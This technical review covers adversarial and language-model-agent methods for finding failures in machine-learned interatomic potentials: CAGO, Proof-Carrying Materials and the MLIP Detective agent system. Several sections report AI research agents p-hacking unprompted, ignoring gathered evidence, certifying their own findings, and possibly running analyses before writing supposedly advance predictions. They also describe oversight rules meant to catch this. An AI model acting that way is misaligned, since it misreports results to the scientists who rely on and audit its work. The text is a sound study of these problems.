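Disagreement within a committee usually understates the real error. Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks*, corrected for this with a method called Calibrated Adversarial Geometry Optimization (CAGO). It first compares the committee's spread, σ̂, with real errors on structures that have reference results, and fits two numbers, a and b, so that

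σ_cal = a · σ̂ᵇ

matches the size of those errors. The user then picks a target error δ (here a force, not a displacement), and the algorithm moves the atoms to minimize

Σ_i (σ_cal,i − δ)²

where the sum runs over the atoms. An attack that maximizes uncertainty can concentrate it all on one or two atoms, whereas this objective pushes every atom toward the same moderate level.

Many potentials don't supply second derivatives, so CAGO instead shifts each coordinate slightly and records the change. At every step, this takes 3N + 7 evaluations per committee member for a repeating cell of N atoms, or 583 for a box of 64 water molecules. These evaluations are quick and can run in parallel.

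Cezar and colleagues tested the method on 40 structures of liquid water with a committee of 20 potentials. They used another neural network as the reference instead of DFT, so checking every error took little compute. The average force error was close to the target with calibration and about twice as large as intended without it. Reliable calibration required about ten committee members, but the attack then worked with only a few of them.

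The calibration held only up to about 0.2 eV/Å. Larger errors are rare in the data used for the fit, so the fit is poor there, and real errors exceeded the target. This is a minor problem for collecting training data, where moderate errors are the most useful. It is more serious in a search for failures, because the method cannot predict the size of the worst errors.

Cezar and colleagues also discarded structures that were too distorted to be useful. In the water runs, they rejected any structure in which two atoms came within 0.75 Å of each other or for which the reference calculation gave a force above 30 eV/Å.

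### Where uncertainty misleads

Both attacks search for higher uncertainty, so they work only if uncertainty rises where error rises. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on carbon. It compared four ways to build an ensemble of 100 models: resampling the data, changing the random starting weights, switching off random parts of a network, and saving one network at different points in its training. On held-out data similar to the training set, energy errors were only 6 to 9 thousandths of an eV per atom.

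The next test stretched and compressed crystals by up to 10%. For graphene and graphite, the predictions were good near the normal spacing, but at large distortions the uncertainty often grew more slowly than the error. The results for diamond were worse. When diamond was stretched, its predicted energy leveled off instead of rising, yet the ensembles' uncertainty stayed low, and most of the DFT values fell outside the predicted range. The training set included 759 diamond configurations, but they hardly overlapped with the atomic environments in this test.

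In some of these tests, the uncertainty stopped rising or fell as the error grew. An attack that seeks higher uncertainty has no gradient to follow where uncertainty is flat, and it moves back toward smaller errors where uncertainty falls. The search can therefore miss the errors that a user would be least likely to suspect.

*Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* reports a similar weakness on a much larger scale. On 3.76 million molecules, the disagreement among four potentials had a rank correlation of only 0.229 with the real energy error. The paper also used disagreement to sort predictions into reliable and unreliable, with a boundary at about 0.07 eV. This sorting was correct 57.6% of the time, while calling every prediction reliable would have been correct 60% of the time. The disagreement did carry some information, because the test labeled exactly half of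 the molecules unreliable, and labeling a random half unreliable would have been correct 50% of the time.

Disagreement about forces seems to be a better guide to error than disagreement about energy. In *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025) found that energy disagreement tracked error poorly for most molecules in a standard dataset, while force disagreement tracked it substantially better. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues had chosen force variance for the same reason.

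Some errors come from the form of the model rather than from missing data. If a model is too inflexible to fit all of its training data, every copy will make much the same errors, so the copies will agree even where they are wrong. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* cites a case of this in MACE-MPA-0's predictions for defects in tungsten. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes an ensemble built to cover such errors. The range of predictions from 500 sampled models missed the reference energy in 2.1% of cases and the reference forces in 3.3%.

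Committees of different models may also do better than committees of near-copies. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) combined eleven universal potentials and compared their disagreement with the real force error on the test set of OMat24, a very large DFT collection. Disagreement and error stayed within about a factor of ten of each other across nearly five orders of magnitude, and low disagreement almost never accompanied a large error. The confidence score built into Orb did worse, giving moderate confidence to some structures with force errors above 10 eV/Å. The result is encouraging for testing released potentials, because the other potentials in the committee already exist. It is weaker evidence about materials unlike those in OMat24, which a failure search would target.

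Another option is to predict reliability directly. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* introduces PROBE, a small classifier that uses a potential's internal description of each atom to estimate whether the energy error will be large. It was right 71.6% of the time overall and about 93% on the quarter of molecules where it was most confident. A search could use such a score instead of committee disagreement, but the classifier learns from reference errors, so it may also be unreliable far from its training data.

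### Searching over compositions

An attack on atomic positions starts from a known structure and never changes its elements. It might reveal that a potential is inaccurate for a stretched bond in one oxide, but it wouldn't show that the potential is unreliable for thallium compounds in general. Basu and Chakraborty designed *Proof-Carrying Materials* to find this broader kind of failure.

Basu and Chakraborty begin with a claim about where a potential is reliable, for example that CHGNet can be trusted for any material whose heaviest element has an atomic number of 83 or less. "Reliable" here means an energy error of at most 2 eV per atom and no predicted force above 50 eV/Å. A material inside the claimed bounds that breaks either limit is a counterexample, and they use the counterexamples to shrink the bounds. The energy limit is loose, about 30 times CHGNet's average error on Matbench Discovery.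 The force limit applies to the predicted force itself, not to its difference from DFT.

An adversary here is anything that proposes the next test. It proposes a list of numbers describing a crystal, such as the number of elements, the highest atomic number, the average electronegativity (how strongly the atoms attract electrons), the volume per atom, the number of atoms in the repeating cell and the band gap. The list may not match any real material, so the program finds the closest match in a benchmark of hypothetical crystals and returns the stored comparison between CHGNet and DFT. Each query takes less than a millisecond.

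Basu and Chakraborty compared six kinds of adversary, giving each 200 queries. Random sampling draws values uniformly within the bounds, and grid sampling spaces them evenly. Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of each feature into equal slices and samples from every slice. Sobol sampling uses a fixed sequence of points that fills the space more evenly than random draws do. The heuristic adversary favors extremes that its designer expects to cause errors, such as heavy elements. The sixth adversary is a language model that receives the results so far and suggests where to look next. It is the only one that Basu and Chakraborty describe as adapting its search to earlier results.

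### What the 200 queries found

| Adversary | Queries that found a counterexample | Distinct materials found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.5% | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.5% | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 22 |
| Sobol sampling | 87% | 138 |
| Random sampling | 86% | 123 |
| Heuristic | 86% | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 30 |

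An adversary can achieve a high counterexample rate by finding the same materials repeatedly. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on every query but found only five distinct materials. Basu and Chakraborty also tried the trivial strategy of setting every feature to its maximum, which scored 100% but found only one material. They therefore judge the adversaries mainly by the number of distinct materials found, and Sobol and random sampling found far more than the others.

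Even those results look poor against the base rate. CHGNet broke the limits on 93.2% of the materials in the benchmark, so almost any material would have been a counterexample. Six of the ten adversaries in the table scored below that rate. Picking 200 different materials from the list without searching would have found about 186 distinct failures, compared with 138 for the best adversary.

The lookup probably explains this shortfall, because picking random points in the space of features does not sample materials evenly. A material with unusual features may be the nearest match for a large empty region, so the program returns it repeatedly, while materials in crowded regions rarely come up. In a scaling test, 1,000 queries reached only 347 distinct materials in a pool of 5,000 and 504 in a pool of 257,000.

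Basu and Chakraborty argue that the language models had a different advantage. The models concentrated on materials with four or more elements, at least one of them very heavy, and found 36 stable materials that CHGNet rejected and no other strategy had found. But the seven language models had 200 queries each, or 1,400 in total. Any search that concentrates that many queries on one kind of material will find examples that an evenly spread search misses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the language models used knowledge of chemistry to choose that kind of material.

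A test with altered labels suggests that they mostly didn't need such knowledge. A language model scored 90% with the features' real names, 88% with anonymous names and 82% with shuffled names. If each condition had 200 queries, the gap between 90% and 88% could easily be due to chance. The shuffled names may have lowered the score somewhat. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the search works through feedback rather than expertise, but random sampling, which had neither, scored 86%. With a base rate of 93.2%, the test could hardly have detected a skilled search, whether the skill came from feedback or expertise.

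The language models were also limited to sending numbers and reading back results. Because they couldn't run simulations or examine structures, and stronger models are now available, the table is weak evidence of what a current model with proper tools could do.

The audit cost $18.13, and Gemini 3 Flash found its 17 materials for $0.05. These costs are low because the DFT results were already in a database. An audit of materials without stored results would need a new DFT calculation for every query.

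Basu and Chakraborty also ran the five search strategies that don't use a language model, again with 200 queries, on models of molecular properties, drug solubility and California house prices. Failures were less common in these three side experiments, which makes the strategies easier to compare.

| Adversary | Molecular properties | Solubility | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 38.0% | 70.0% | 58.5% |
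| Sobol | 37.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| Latin hypercube | 34.0% | 60.7% | 38.3% |
| Random | 33.3% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Heuristic | 11.5% | 80.3% | 16.2% |

The heuristic adversary was clearly the best strategy on solubility and clearly the worst on the other two. For molecular properties, its designers had assumed that large, polar molecules would produce the most errors, but the errors were spread more widely. A guided search can find more failures than evenly spread sampling if its assumption is right, but it can miss most of them if the assumption is wrong. The rates still count repeated finds, so they don't show which strategy found the most distinct failures.

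### The DFT check of 20 materials

Basu and Chakraborty then ran new DFT calculations on 20 of the materials. They started with 811 that were stable according to DFT but not according to CHGNet, excluded those with elements heavier than barium or cells of more than 24 atoms, and chose the 20 with the largest energy errors. All 20 calculations converged, meaning that the DFT program settled on a consistent distribution of electrons, though two converged only after the researchers enlarged the cell to four or five times its volume. For the other 18, the largest DFT force was typically about 12 times the largest CHGNet force. In a copper–zinc alloy with seven copper atoms per zinc atom, the largest force was 557 eV/Å with DFT and 36 eV/Å with CHGNet.

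These calculations used artificial structures instead of the real crystal structures. Each had the right atoms and cell volume, but the program placed the atoms at positions derived from the golden ratio. This avoids accidental symmetry and gives the same positions every time, but it ignores how the atoms bond. The largest DFT force in the 18 artificial structures ranged from 61 to 2,222 eV/Å, compared with almost zero in a relaxed crystal. The 30 eV/Å filter that Cezar and colleagues applied to their water structures would have removed all 18.

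The force limit also gives the wrong result here. DFT forces exceed 50 eV/Å on all 18 structures, so a perfect potential would fail on every one. CHGNet passes on 13 of them only because the forces it predicts are much too small. The same problem affects the comparison between potentials. CHGNet's failure rate of 31% on the 5,000 artificial structures looks better than MACE's 73% or TensorNet's 76%, but MACE and TensorNet may have failed more often because they more accurately predicted the large forces on atoms in impossible positions. Checking this would require DFT calculations on those structures.

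Basu and Chakraborty defend the artificial structures by arguing that a model with the right physics should predict forces of about the right size for any arrangement of atoms. That standard is reasonable for a perfect potential, but screening requires accuracy near relaxed crystals, and CHGNet was trained on relaxations of ordinary crystals. They also treat the 20 converged DFT calculations as confirmation that the failures are genuine. Convergence shows that the calculations worked, not that the structures were realistic or that CHGNet would misjudge the actual crystals.

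In a further test, they used CHGNet to relax all 20 structures. The energy fell by 4 to 15 eV per atom. They took this as a sign that CHGNet's whole energy surface is wrong for these materials, but a large drop is expected when atoms start in such bad positions. Eighteen of the relaxations settled into a minimum. It would be more useful to know whether those minima match the ones that DFT finds, but the test did not compare them.

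Basu and Chakraborty compared only forces, because their DFT program and CHGNet measure energy from different zero points. Subtracting the relaxed crystal's energy from the artificial structure's energy, separately for each method, would have removed this difference. Comparing the resulting energies could have been fairer than comparing forces.

### The recall of 0.07

*Proof-Carrying Materials* reports a recall of 0.07 for CHGNet. This is hard to reconcile with CHGNet's recall of 0.758 on Matbench Discovery, especially because both results are for version 0.3.0.

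Basu and Chakraborty's cut-off is the looser one, also accepting materials up to 0.025 eV per atom above the hull, so a stricter definition of stability cannot explain the gap. Their figures point to a problem in the procedure. The screen passed 7% of the stable materials but 10.7% of the unstable ones, which is worse than random selection. Together with the reported precision of 0.47, these rates imply that about 58% of the materials were stable. The share in Matbench Discovery's test set is 15%, and the slightly looser cut-off seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

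Other parts of the same paper report recalls of 0.676 and 0.50 for CHGNet. Those come from screening simulations that class a material as trusted when its predicted force is below 50 eV/Å, which does not measure stability. None of the three values can replace the benchmark's 0.758.

The energy errors are also hard to reconcile with the benchmark. If the base failure rate of 93.2% and CHGNet's force-failure rate of 31.1% describe the same 5,000 materials, then at least 62% of the materials had energy errors above 2 eV per atom. On Matbench Discovery, CHGNet's root-mean-square error is 0.103 eV per atom. Even if that came entirely from materials with errors of exactly 2 eV, they could make up only

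0.103² / 2² ≈ 0.3%

of the test set. There is one loophole, because Matbench Discovery replaces errors of 5 eV per atom or more with a default value. But it also counts those materials as predicted unstable, so they can include at most the 24% of stable materials that CHGNet misses.

At least some of the stored CHGNet values most likely came from artificial structures and the DFT values from relaxed crystals, although Basu and Chakraborty state that the stored comparisons describe relaxed structures. Their list of the most important failures gives predicted forces of 34 to 108 eV/Å, which are normal for the artificial structures but would be extraordinary for relaxed crystals. If the values were mixed in this way, most of the "errors" would be the energy difference between two arrangements of the same atoms.

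This also affects the individual examples. The check on TlBiSe₂, the best-known material on the list, used an artificial structure too, so it doesn't show that CHGNet would reject the real crystal. The comparison with a second DFT database makes a mistake in the DFT values less likely, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about how the CHGNet values were obtained.

### Whether the potentials fail on different materials

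In Basu and Chakraborty's results, CHGNet, MACE and TensorNet failed on the same structures more often than expected by chance. Of the 1,553 structures on which CHGNet exceeded the force limit, MACE also exceeded it on 1,335, or 86%. If the two potentials failed independently, the overlap would be about 73%, MACE's overall failure rate. TensorNet exceeded the limit on 94% of the structures where MACE did, against about 76% expected by chance. These counts contradict Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that each potential has its own blind spots, which they drew because the predicted forces were almost uncorrelated and the failures were "largely disjoint".

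The correlations can be close to zero despite this overlap because the usual correlation coefficient is very sensitive to extreme values. MACE predicted forces above 1,000 eV/Å for some structures where CHGNet predicted moderate ones, and a few such cases can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. A rank correlation would have been more informative.

The paper's extended data also fit poorly with the claim. They show a correlation of 0.69 between the errors of CHGNet and TensorNet, and TensorNet fails on 97.8% of the structures where CHGNet fails. This need not contradict the near-zero figure for the same pair, which concerns the largest force rather than the error. But neither result is good evidence about shared blind spots. A potential that fails on most of the structures it is tested on will also fail on most of those that another potential gets wrong.

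*Proof-Carrying Materials* also reports that a potential's uncertainty does not predict these failures. For 200 materials, Basu and Chakraborty shifted the atoms by about 0.01 Å in five random ways and measured how much CHGNet's prediction varied. This variation had a correlation of 0.039 with failure, indistinguishable from zero. They describe this method as the one used in CAGO, but CAGO measures disagreement within a committee of separately trained potentials. The variation under small shifts mostly reflects how steep the energy surface is at that point, so the result gives no evidence about whether a committee would have caught the failures.

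### What remains of the findings

CHGNet badly underestimates forces in the 18 distorted structures. DFT and CHGNet evaluated the same atomic arrangements, so this result doesn't depend on the stored energies or the stability labels. The error could matter in simulations where atoms collide at high energy, such as those of radiation damage, but it has little bearing on screening, where relaxation starts from a plausible crystal.

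The evidence that errors are worse for some chemistries than others is much weaker. CHGNet disagreed with DFT more for f-block elements, which include the rare earths and uranium, than for other elements (p = 0.042). A real difference would be plausible, since these elements are scarce in the training data, but the disagreement comes from the same doubtful comparisons. A classifier that Basu and Chakraborty trained to predict force failures relied mainly on the number of atoms in the cell, the volume per atom and the highest atomic number. The first two help determine how close together the golden-ratio rule puts the atoms, so the classifier may have learned which artificial structures have the most tightly packed atoms.

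The general method does not depend on artificial structures. Matbench Discovery's relaxed reference results are public, and CHGNet incorrectly predicts the stability of about 15% of the test materials. If the adversaries searched for those errors, their results could differ. Random choice would find about 30 failures in 200 queries, while a skilled search could find up to six times as many, so a poor search would be easy to recognize.

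## How a language-model agent investigates a potential

The search methods covered so far move atoms or change a list of numbers, and their designers decided in advance what to calculate and what would count as an error. MLIP Detective, which Okuno and colleagues built at Preferred Networks, leaves more of these decisions to language-model agents. The agents write and run their own simulations, form hypotheses about where and why a potential fails, and gather evidence on whether a DFT check is worthwhile. Each run examines one target model and ends with a single candidate failure mode for a human expert to judge.

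### Searching over tests instead of materials

MLIP Detective searches over test protocols, each of which pairs a set of related atomic configurations with a quantity to compute from them, such as an energy barrier. In *Proof-Carrying Materials*, an adversary instead proposes numbers that describe a crystal, and the program looks up one stored comparison with DFT.

Many errors only show up when several predictions are compared. To look for a barrier that stops a molecule from leaving a surface, an agent lifts the molecule in small steps and computes

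B = max E(z) − E(∞)

where E(z) is the energy with the molecule at height z and E(∞) is the energy once it has left. Suppose a potential predicts −250.10 eV with the molecule 1 Å above its resting position. Nothing about that number looks wrong. If the same potential predicts −250.30 eV for the molecule far away, there is a barrier of at least 0.20 eV, which may or may not be real.

The dissociation limit is similar. When two fragments A and B are far enough apart to stop interacting, their joint energy must equal the sum of their separate energies:

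E(A and B, far apart) = E(A) + E(B)

Checking this takes three calculations. A potential could predict each fragment's energy correctly and still break the rule, so testing only isolated fragments would not reveal the violation.

Protocols also make it easier to find where an error stops, because an agent can change only the molecule or only the metal. In a search over feature vectors, changing one number may return a material that differs in several other ways, because the program picks the nearest match from a fixed list.

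Metamorphic testing, a term from software engineering, means checking how the results of several runs relate to each other. It is useful when nobody knows the right answer for any single run, but the test itself may be wrong. In *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed rules for screening such tests on neural networks that simulate fluids. A broken relation counts against the model only if the relation applies to that case and the tolerance is larger than the numerical error of the measurement. For example, they rejected a test based on a law for incompressible flow when the simulation involved compressible air around a wing. An agent that invents its own protocols for a potential can also create invalid tests, and several of MLIP Detective's rules guard against this.

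### What the agents start with

A run has four main inputs: the target potential, its results on existing benchmarks, a committee of separately trained potentials, and an inspection specification. The agent can use the benchmark results to choose where to look first. In one run, 5 of 36 systems had large errors. All five combined nickel or cobalt with an oxygen atom or an oxygen-containing molecule, a pattern that an average over the 36 systems would have hidden.

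People wrote the inspection specification. It sets out eight constraints, each with a physical explanation, a way to check it without DFT and a numerical threshold.

| Constraint | What should hold |
|---|---|
| Energy–force consistency | The force on each atom is the downhill slope of the energy, F = −∇E |
| Translational invariance | Moving an isolated system leaves its energy unchanged, and the forces on its atoms add up to zero |
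| Short-range repulsion | The energy rises steeply when two atoms get very close |
| Elastic stability | Small strains raise the energy of a crystal known to be stable |
| Symmetry preservation | The predictions respect the symmetry of the structure |
| Stress–strain consistency | The stress matches the change in energy as the crystal deforms |
| Dissociation limit | Fragments far apart have the same total energy as they do separately |
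| Smoothness | The potential energy surface has no sudden jumps or kinks |

A potential's energies and forces should be consistent for any set of atoms, but whether it should predict elastic stability depends on the crystal. For example, titanium's high-temperature form is elastically unstable in calculations at absolute zero, so an accurate potential should predict that instability. An agent that wrongly listed this form as stable would report a false failure.

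Agents skip any constraint that the target's design guarantees. For example, if a potential calculates its forces by differentiating the energy, the agents have little reason to test energy–force consistency. Okuno and colleagues also did not mention specific materials, datasets or known failures in the specification or the agents' instructions, because a discovery might then show only that the agents had followed a hint.

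### The search loop

A single Detective Agent directs the investigation, and several Probe Agents run the simulations. Both are instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with access to files, a command line, Python and the potentials. Each Probe Agent works in its own session from a brief that the Detective Agent writes. The loop is:

```
read the benchmark results, specification and evidence memory
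list possible failures of the target

repeat:
    choose one hypothesis by importance and severity
    record the checks the target is expected to fail

    in parallel, for each Probe Agent:
        design a protocol for one part of the hypothesis
        run it on the target and every committee model
        return a report
    (at least one probe measures the effect in realistic use)

    review the reports against the record and the specification
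    add the reports and the decision to the evidence memory

    if the evidence is strong enough:
        write an escalation report and stop
    otherwise:
        reject or revise the hypothesis and update the list

after the loop:
    a human expert confirms or refutes the finding,
    using DFT where needed
```

The Detective Agent pursues one hypothesis at a time so that each result can inform the next choice. An earlier prototype pursued several at once, launching eight probes on separate subjects, including elastic stability, short-range repulsion and the energies of clean surfaces. One probe found the false barrier for carbon monoxide on copper, and another found a minor problem. But the prototype ran only one probe per hypothesis, so it never tested whether the barrier mattered in practice. It also had no memory of earlier results.

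**Declaring the expected failure.** Before launching any probes, the Detective Agent must record which structures the probes will cover, what quantity they will measure and which checks it expects the potential to fail. In the run that began with nickel and cobalt, it predicted that the same error would appear on six more metals, and that it would appear with fluorine but not with sulfur.

Okuno and colleagues give three reasons for this rule. The Detective Agent both proposes the hypothesis and judges the evidence, so without a record it could reinterpret any odd result as the failure it had expected. The declaration also commits it to predictions about cases nobody has calculated yet, which is a harder test than explaining cases it has already seen. Finally, the expert later uses the declared checks as the criteria for a verdict.

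The first concern is realistic. P-hacking means trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives the desired result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites research in which autonomous AI scientists did this frequently and without human direction. It also notes that declaring an analysis in advance offers little protection when a researcher can rerun the model at any time. The Detective Agent has the same weakness, because a potential gives an answer quickly and the agent has the tools to run one before it writes its declaration. The rule is only a written instruction, so an auditor would need the logs to check whether the agent followed it.

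A record of predictions also keeps the failed ones visible. Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, used agents to study neural networks that simulate the climate. They wrote down 41 predictions before a set of year-long simulations, and 12 came true. If they had reported only those 12, their method would have looked much more reliable than it was.

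The probes test different parts of the hypothesis, such as where the failure occurs, what causes it and whether it matters. Every Probe Agent must run the same protocol on the target and all committee models, because a difference in settings could otherwise look like a difference between the potentials. Its report must include the atomic structures, so that others can repeat the calculation, and give the severity as a quantity, such as a barrier height in eV, which is more informative than a pass or fail.

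The hypothesis in the brief is precise, but the method is left open because Okuno and colleagues wanted the Probe Agents to design their own diagnostics instead of working through a fixed list. In the run described above, all three Probe Agents independently switched SevenNet-Omni between output channels trained on different data, and the results became important evidence about the cause of the error.

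The evidence memory is a file that agents can add to but not rewrite. It holds the declarations, the probe reports, the reasons for each rejection and the expert's later verdicts. Rejected hypotheses stay in it, which helps later runs avoid repeating the work, but a mistaken rejection could also steer them away from a real failure. The full reports from settled runs go into an archive that the agents cannot open, because Okuno and colleagues were concerned that old reports would bias new hypotheses.

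### What the agent may conclude

After reviewing the reports, the Detective Agent can reject a candidate or escalate it to a human expert. It can never confirm a failure.

Research on other scientific agents supports this restriction. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. In 68% of the recorded runs, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered. They revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. The exact rates may not apply to MLIP Detective, which used the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The rates are also somewhat uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, labeled the steps in each run.

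More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers gave agents altered data that supported a different answer from the original. The agents followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. When the researchers removed the key evidence, agents often reported that the data no longer supported an answer but still gave the original one.

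It is less clear whether MLIP Detective's written rules improve the reasoning itself. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the software around the language model accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. However, they compared two general-purpose ways of letting a model use tools, neither of which required an agent to declare its predictions or submit its findings to an outside judge. Their result is therefore little evidence about rules of that kind. Even if the rules don't improve reasoning, preventing the agent from confirming failures itself limits the harm from bad reasoning.

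**The agents do not use DFT during a run.** They work only with potentials and physical constraints. DFT comes after escalation, with one calculation for each configuration in the proposed check, which keeps the amount of computation manageable. One Probe Agent tested 112 combinations of metal and adsorbate (the atom or molecule on the surface) with five model settings, for a total of 560 cases, and the resulting escalation called for 11 DFT calculations. However, the agents cannot find out during a run that DFT contradicts them, so a mistaken hypothesis may use up the run's only escalation.

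Breaking an exact physical law is enough to show that a potential has failed, whereas disagreement between models is only a reason for suspicion. When the models disagree, the Detective Agent looks for the model that departs furthest from the expected physics, which is not always the one whose numbers differ most from the rest. If that model is the target, the region is worth investigating even if the committee doesn't fully agree or other models also behave strangely there.

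**When every model shows the anomaly,** the agents are to suspect the protocol, for instance because its simulation cell is too small. This rule could hide a real error. When the agents switched SevenNet-Omni to a channel called MPA, its energies for the affected metal–adsorbate combinations rose by an average of 4.8 eV, toward the error they had seen in MACE-MPA-0. If every committee member had been trained on similar data, the target would not have stood out, and the agents could have blamed the test. The committee therefore needs models with different training data, not just different designs.

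The required realistic test measures an error's effect in use, and might involve a solid, a complete reaction or a simulation at working temperature. The other probes often use simple, idealized structures because these expose an error most clearly. Requiring a realistic test saves experts time by filtering out errors that disappear in practice, but a single test cannot cover every use of a general-purpose potential.

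### The escalation report

The prototype's reports had no fixed format, and reviewing them took more human effort. The current version requires seven parts:

1. **Finding.** One or two sentences on the failure, with the benchmark result that prompted the search.
2. **Type.** Whether the evidence is a broken exact law or a disagreement between models. For a broken law, DFT only supplies the correct values. For a disagreement, DFT decides whether the target is wrong.
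3. **Application failure.** The effect measured in realistic use, along with the conditions under which the failure does not matter.
4. **Figure.** A single plot that makes the anomaly obvious.
5. **Minimal reproduction.** A script that runs in minutes and prints the main numbers.
6. **DFT verification card.** The structures to calculate, the expected cost, ready-to-run input files and a table that maps each possible DFT outcome to a verdict.
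7. **Confounds closed.** Up to five alternative explanations that the agents tested and ruled out.

The decision table comes from the declaration that the Detective Agent wrote before the probes ran. Suppose the target predicts a barrier of 0.20 eV and the committee predicts none. The table might read:

| Barrier according to DFT | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 eV | Confirmed: the target's barrier is false |
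| 0.05 to 0.15 eV | Unresolved: the target exaggerates a real barrier |
| Above 0.15 eV | Refuted: the barrier is largely real |

Fixing the boundaries in advance prevents the agent and the expert from choosing them to fit the result. A middle row is useful because DFT will not always give a clear answer. The expert still has the final say and can decide that the table was badly designed.

The reproduction script and input files save work, but they come from the same agents that proposed the failure. *Beyond Execution* (2026) warns that research agents can run a misleading experiment while producing technically valid files. A script that prints the same barrier twice shows that the calculation is repeatable, but the molecule may still have followed an implausible path, or the DFT settings may have been unsuitable. The expert therefore needs to check the setup as well as the result.

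### Where the procedure breaks down

The inspection specification limits what the agents look for. Okuno and colleagues report that the agents reliably test the listed constraints and closely related ones, but rarely propose a new class of failure. For example, the eight constraints do not include thermal equilibrium, which three of Hänseroth and Dreßler's fourteen probes test. The agents would probably miss a potential that violated only the laws of thermal equilibrium. A person currently has to revise the specification to extend the search to a new kind of failure.

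Expert time limits the number of findings. Running more agents would produce more escalation reports, but an expert has to read each one and often arrange new calculations. One of the three published findings, which concerns pairs of atoms in SevenNet-Omni, is still unresolved. Its verification card lists only 32 small DFT calculations, but ordinary DFT is unreliable for some of these pairs, and a firm answer would require methods that need more computation. Okuno and colleagues prioritized the other findings because they matter more in practice.

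One proposal is to automate the quality control of reports and give agents a larger role in verification, while leaving the verdict to the expert. This would save time but remove some of the independent checking that makes the verdict valuable.

Nobody has yet measured how much each rule contributes. Okuno and colleagues have not repeated the search many times, compared it with random or expert-designed searches, or tested it without the memory, the committee or the impact probe. The reasons for the rules are sensible, but a strong language model with the same tools and far fewer instructions might find the same failures.

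### Related agents

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the closest comparable system, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. Its agent studies one fixed potential and tries to explain which crystal structure the potential favors for each compound in a family, such as the dioxides. The agent aims to understand the potential's behavior, whether or not that behavior is correct.

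The agent assigns each hypothesis a probability and can change it only by attaching evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as supported at 0.8 or above and as refuted at 0.2 or below. Unlike MLIP Detective's written instructions, these limits are built into the software, which rejects any verdict that breaks them. Each entry in the record is cryptographically linked to the previous one, which makes tampering easier to detect.

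Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that had the same language model and simulation tools but not the protocol, in three runs each. The comparison agent, which had no tool for recording beliefs, spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. The results therefore show that the protocol produces a clearer record, but not that it produces better conclusions.

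The main weakness is that the agent certifies its own evidence and decides for itself whether each hypothesis is supported. Every hypothesis that it initially rated above 0.7 was later marked as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have judged those hypotheses well or may not have tested them rigorously enough. The system also has no committee and no DFT, so it can describe what a potential does but not whether it is correct. They propose adding DFT tools and an independent agent to audit the evidence.

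Other agents work with potentials for different purposes:

- The agent in *El Agente Potente* (2026) compared three potentials on the stiffness of 1,000 crystals at a user's request.
- The agent in *Harnessing AtomisticSkills for Agentic Atomistic Research* (2026) tested four potentials on a battery electrolyte and then fine-tuned a MACE model for it.
- Osaro, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *MLIPilot*, had agents edit training code and keep or undo each change according to a fixed scorecard.

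All three could reveal a weak model, but their agents work on predefined tasks. MLIP Detective's agents have to decide what to test.

The climate study by Pantiukhin and colleagues is closer in method. Agents directed by humans changed groups of weights inside the networks, recorded the predictions and audited each other's findings. They also compared many of their changes with random changes of the same size. In 11 of 20 model components, scaling a typical group of weights by 0.9 altered the first forecast step no more than a random change did. MLIP Detective has no equivalent control. One option would be to give its Probe Agents randomly chosen hypotheses alongside the serious ones and count how often they report a convincing anomaly for the random ones.

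## What the agent found in three published cases

Okuno and colleagues have published three of MLIP Detective's findings. Two concern MACE-MPA-0, which predicts that oxygen and fluorine stick weakly or not at all to certain metals, and also predicts a false energy barrier to carbon monoxide leaving copper. The third is that SevenNet-Omni predicts an attraction between distant atoms. Only the copper barrier prompted new DFT calculations.

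### Oxygen and fluorine on metal surfaces

Adsorption is the sticking of an atom or molecule, called the adsorbate, to a surface. In a calculation, the surface is a slab a few atomic layers thick with empty space above it. The relative energy compares the combined system with its separate parts:

E_rel = E(slab with adsorbate) − E(clean slab) − E(isolated adsorbate)

A negative value means the adsorbate has less energy on the surface than away from it. A positive value is physically possible, because an atom can rest in a local energy minimum that is higher than the energy of the separated state. But oxygen binds strongly to nickel, so MACE-MPA-0's value of +3.09 eV for that pair is not credible.

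The error comes from the reference data. In PBE, each electron partly repels itself, so electrons spread out too much. This matters most in oxides of transition metals, where some electrons should stay on individual atoms. The Hubbard U correction counteracts the spreading by adding a penalty for partly filled orbitals:

E(PBE+U) = E(PBE) + Σ (U/2) · λ(1 − λ)

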